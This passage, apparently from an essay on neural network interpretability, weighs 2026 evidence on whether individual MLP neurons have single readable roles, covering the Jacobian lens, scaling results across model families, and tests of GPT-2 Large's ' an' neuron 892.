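- A model simulated the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. Using these values in place of the removed neuron repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired.
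- An agent wrote new text to activate the neuron. Some of it produced higher activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These results are far better than those for GPT-2 XL in 2023, but the first result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time whether the neuron fires or not. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. Using random text for comparison also makes the test easier. For a neuron like 892, a harder test would compare passages that end just before " an" with passages that end just before " a".

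The 73 per cent is a share of the increase in loss that could be undone, not of the whole increase. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be undone, the simulation would undo about 0.0058. Even so, this test comes closer than the first to supporting a causal claim, because a description scores well only if it captures the activations that affect the model's predictions.

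Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. They found that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the better a description of the neuron predicts it. Most of a neuron's effect comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Earlier researchers usually studied what makes a neuron fire, and researchers in late 2026 also studied what it contributes to the output. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that seemed to have several unrelated functions. In many of those cases, it was detecting that "boat" would come next. The software had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text.

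Shone and Dunlap apply the same idea to three standard objections to studying single neurons: that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes between layers, and that facts depend on many neurons. One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which fires both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes "John" in both contexts, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name. Like OLMo's "when" neuron, it promotes its word through negative activations.

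In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This doesn't conflict with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because the studies counted different things:

| Work | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Neurons with a single or dominant mode | A majority |
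| Shone and Dunlap | Includes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | About 1% or fewer |

To read the output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026. At each layer, it assigns every token a vector:

score of a token = w_out · (that token's Jacobian lens vector)

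Miller and Neo's congruence uses the unembedding vector, so it measures only the direct effect. The Jacobian lens vector measures how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer affects the token's final score, averaged over many prompts and including effects through later layers. It would give a first estimate of how much of neuron 892's effect is direct, which Nanda asked about, but an average can't show what happens on a particular prompt.

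Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which gives some support for comparing neurons at different depths.

A neuron more easily counts as having one role if it is judged by its output rather than by its triggers. An ungated neuron adds the same vector every time, so it has only one output to interpret, however varied its triggers are. By this standard, the " though" neuron that also promotes " however" has a single role, since the two words have much the same function, but it still doesn't control only one word.

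Whether this standard is right depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know which word a neuron promotes can ignore the difference between the password tool and the Gospel, but the difference matters to someone who uses the same neuron to detect religious text, because every mention of the password tool would be a false alarm.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons for both detection and steering. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, where only a neuron's output vector matters, they worked about as well as trained methods.

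Researchers also need to test the effects of learned features. *The Story So Far* describes how Anthropic blocked features for security risks and unsafe code in Claude Mythos to make it less aggressive. The model became more aggressive, apparently because those features had helped it recognise and avoid risky actions.

### The objection from larger models

The 23-model study by inneratom-ai, published on 28 November 2026, was a reply to both Goodfire publications. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grew 36-fold between the smallest and largest models, and the number needed grew 20.5-fold. If the relationship is a power law, doubling the number of neurons raises the number needed by about 79 per cent. The rise was smaller in the other three families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

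| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, while one shared expert is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, and left the shared expert intact. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. Ranking all of them together lowers the requirement to 12 per cent for the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss.

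The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly French text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in French. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens using k-means clustering instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. No one has done this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

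A small rise in loss may mean a large drop in ability, as Bushnaq argued about autoencoders. For example, if ten times the training compute lowered the loss by 10 per cent (an invented rate), a 2.9 per cent rise in loss would be equivalent to losing nearly half of the training compute.

These results weaken the claim that networks are sparse, but they don't show that neurons are unreadable. A model could need 286,000 neurons for each token, and each neuron could still have a clear role. Explaining a whole prediction would then take a lot of work, but a claim about one neuron would be unaffected. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent estimate directly in a separate study.

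### The objection from the choice of text

testingthewaters argues that the choice of text decides how readable a model looks. A major reason for studying a model's internals is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so explanations that work on familiar text are not enough. Besides gibberish and glitch tokens, the post suggests system prompts and attempts to make the model break its rules. It also proposes a simple standard for an explanation, which should tell us more about the model's behaviour than we could learn by reading the prompt.

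This is a broader version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning that a neuron can follow a different pattern in each dataset. The text that Goodfire's agents wrote partly addresses this concern, because it activated neurons more strongly than any text in the corpus. But the agents started from the description, so their success shows that the described trigger works without ruling out others.

Goodfire doesn't appear to have answered either post, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Arora and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap work elsewhere, so their findings are useful independent support, though neither team repeated Goodfire's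 experiments.

### Positions in between

Superposition could exist in one part of a model and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. Four reasons support this view:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
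- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the resulting errors would probably cost more than it gained.
- A method that splits a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

GPT-2 Large illustrates the second reason. Its 184,320 neurons write to a stream with only 1,280 entries, or 144 neurons per entry. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, so even if each neuron had one clear role, their contributions would overlap.

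An older hypothesis allows a layer to contain both readable neurons and hidden features. Anthropic trained models with SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* suggests that these models had two tiers of features. Those that line up with neurons dominate whenever they are present, while the others have a large effect only when no such feature is active. If ordinary models work similarly, studying only strong activations would make neurons look easy to interpret while missing the second tier.

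Other researchers have continued to develop learned features. A month after Cammarata's essay, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaced both the MLPs and the attention in GPT-2 with transcoders. Roughly 10 to 20 features are active for each token in the parts that determine where a head attends. This method covers attention, which a study of neurons leaves out because attention heads have no MLP neurons.

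Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise sparse autoencoders, has moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing models into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) attributes the change largely to the need for safety research that is useful within about 18 months. Studying neurons is also a way of decomposing a model, so the change isn't evidence that neurons are the better unit.

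### What each side's evidence implies for " an"

If most neurons have one main function, a neuron that specialises in " an" is unsurprising. But the estimates that suggest they do come from newer models with gated neurons, whereas the 1.7 per cent comes from GPT-2 XL, a close relative of GPT-2 Large. Until someone applies the 2026 methods to GPT-2, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the models and how much to the methods.

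Even if the 90 per cent figure were reliable, it would be an average over neurons, so it couldn't replace Miller and Neo's tests of neuron 892. Saying that a neuron has one main function and some related lesser ones is also a weaker claim than saying that it controls a single word.

The patching result would hold even if superposition is common in GPT-2, because Miller and Neo changed a real activation in the model itself. But superposition would make it harder to say what the neuron represents when it is weakly active, since those activations could come from other concepts.

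A percentile isn't a safe way to separate strong activations from weak ones for a word as specific as " an". In Miller and Neo's sample of 10 million tokens, the top 3 per cent of activations would cover 300,000 positions. The token " an" occurred only about 12,000 times, so at least 96 per cent of those positions came before a different token. The range in which neuron 892's activations can be interpreted is probably much narrower than the top 3 per cent, and the corpus test supports a clear interpretation only for activations of around 10 and above.

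To test whether neuron 892 is part of something larger, one could train a transcoder on the MLP in layer 31 and look for learned features that promote " an". If one feature fires in the same places as the neuron and has nearly the same output vector, the two approaches have found the same thing. If the feature also includes contributions from several other neurons, and removing all of these has a much larger effect than removing neuron 892 alone, the feature is the better unit for explaining the choice. The comparison should include the transcoder's error, because the part of the MLP's output that no feature explains could also promote " an".
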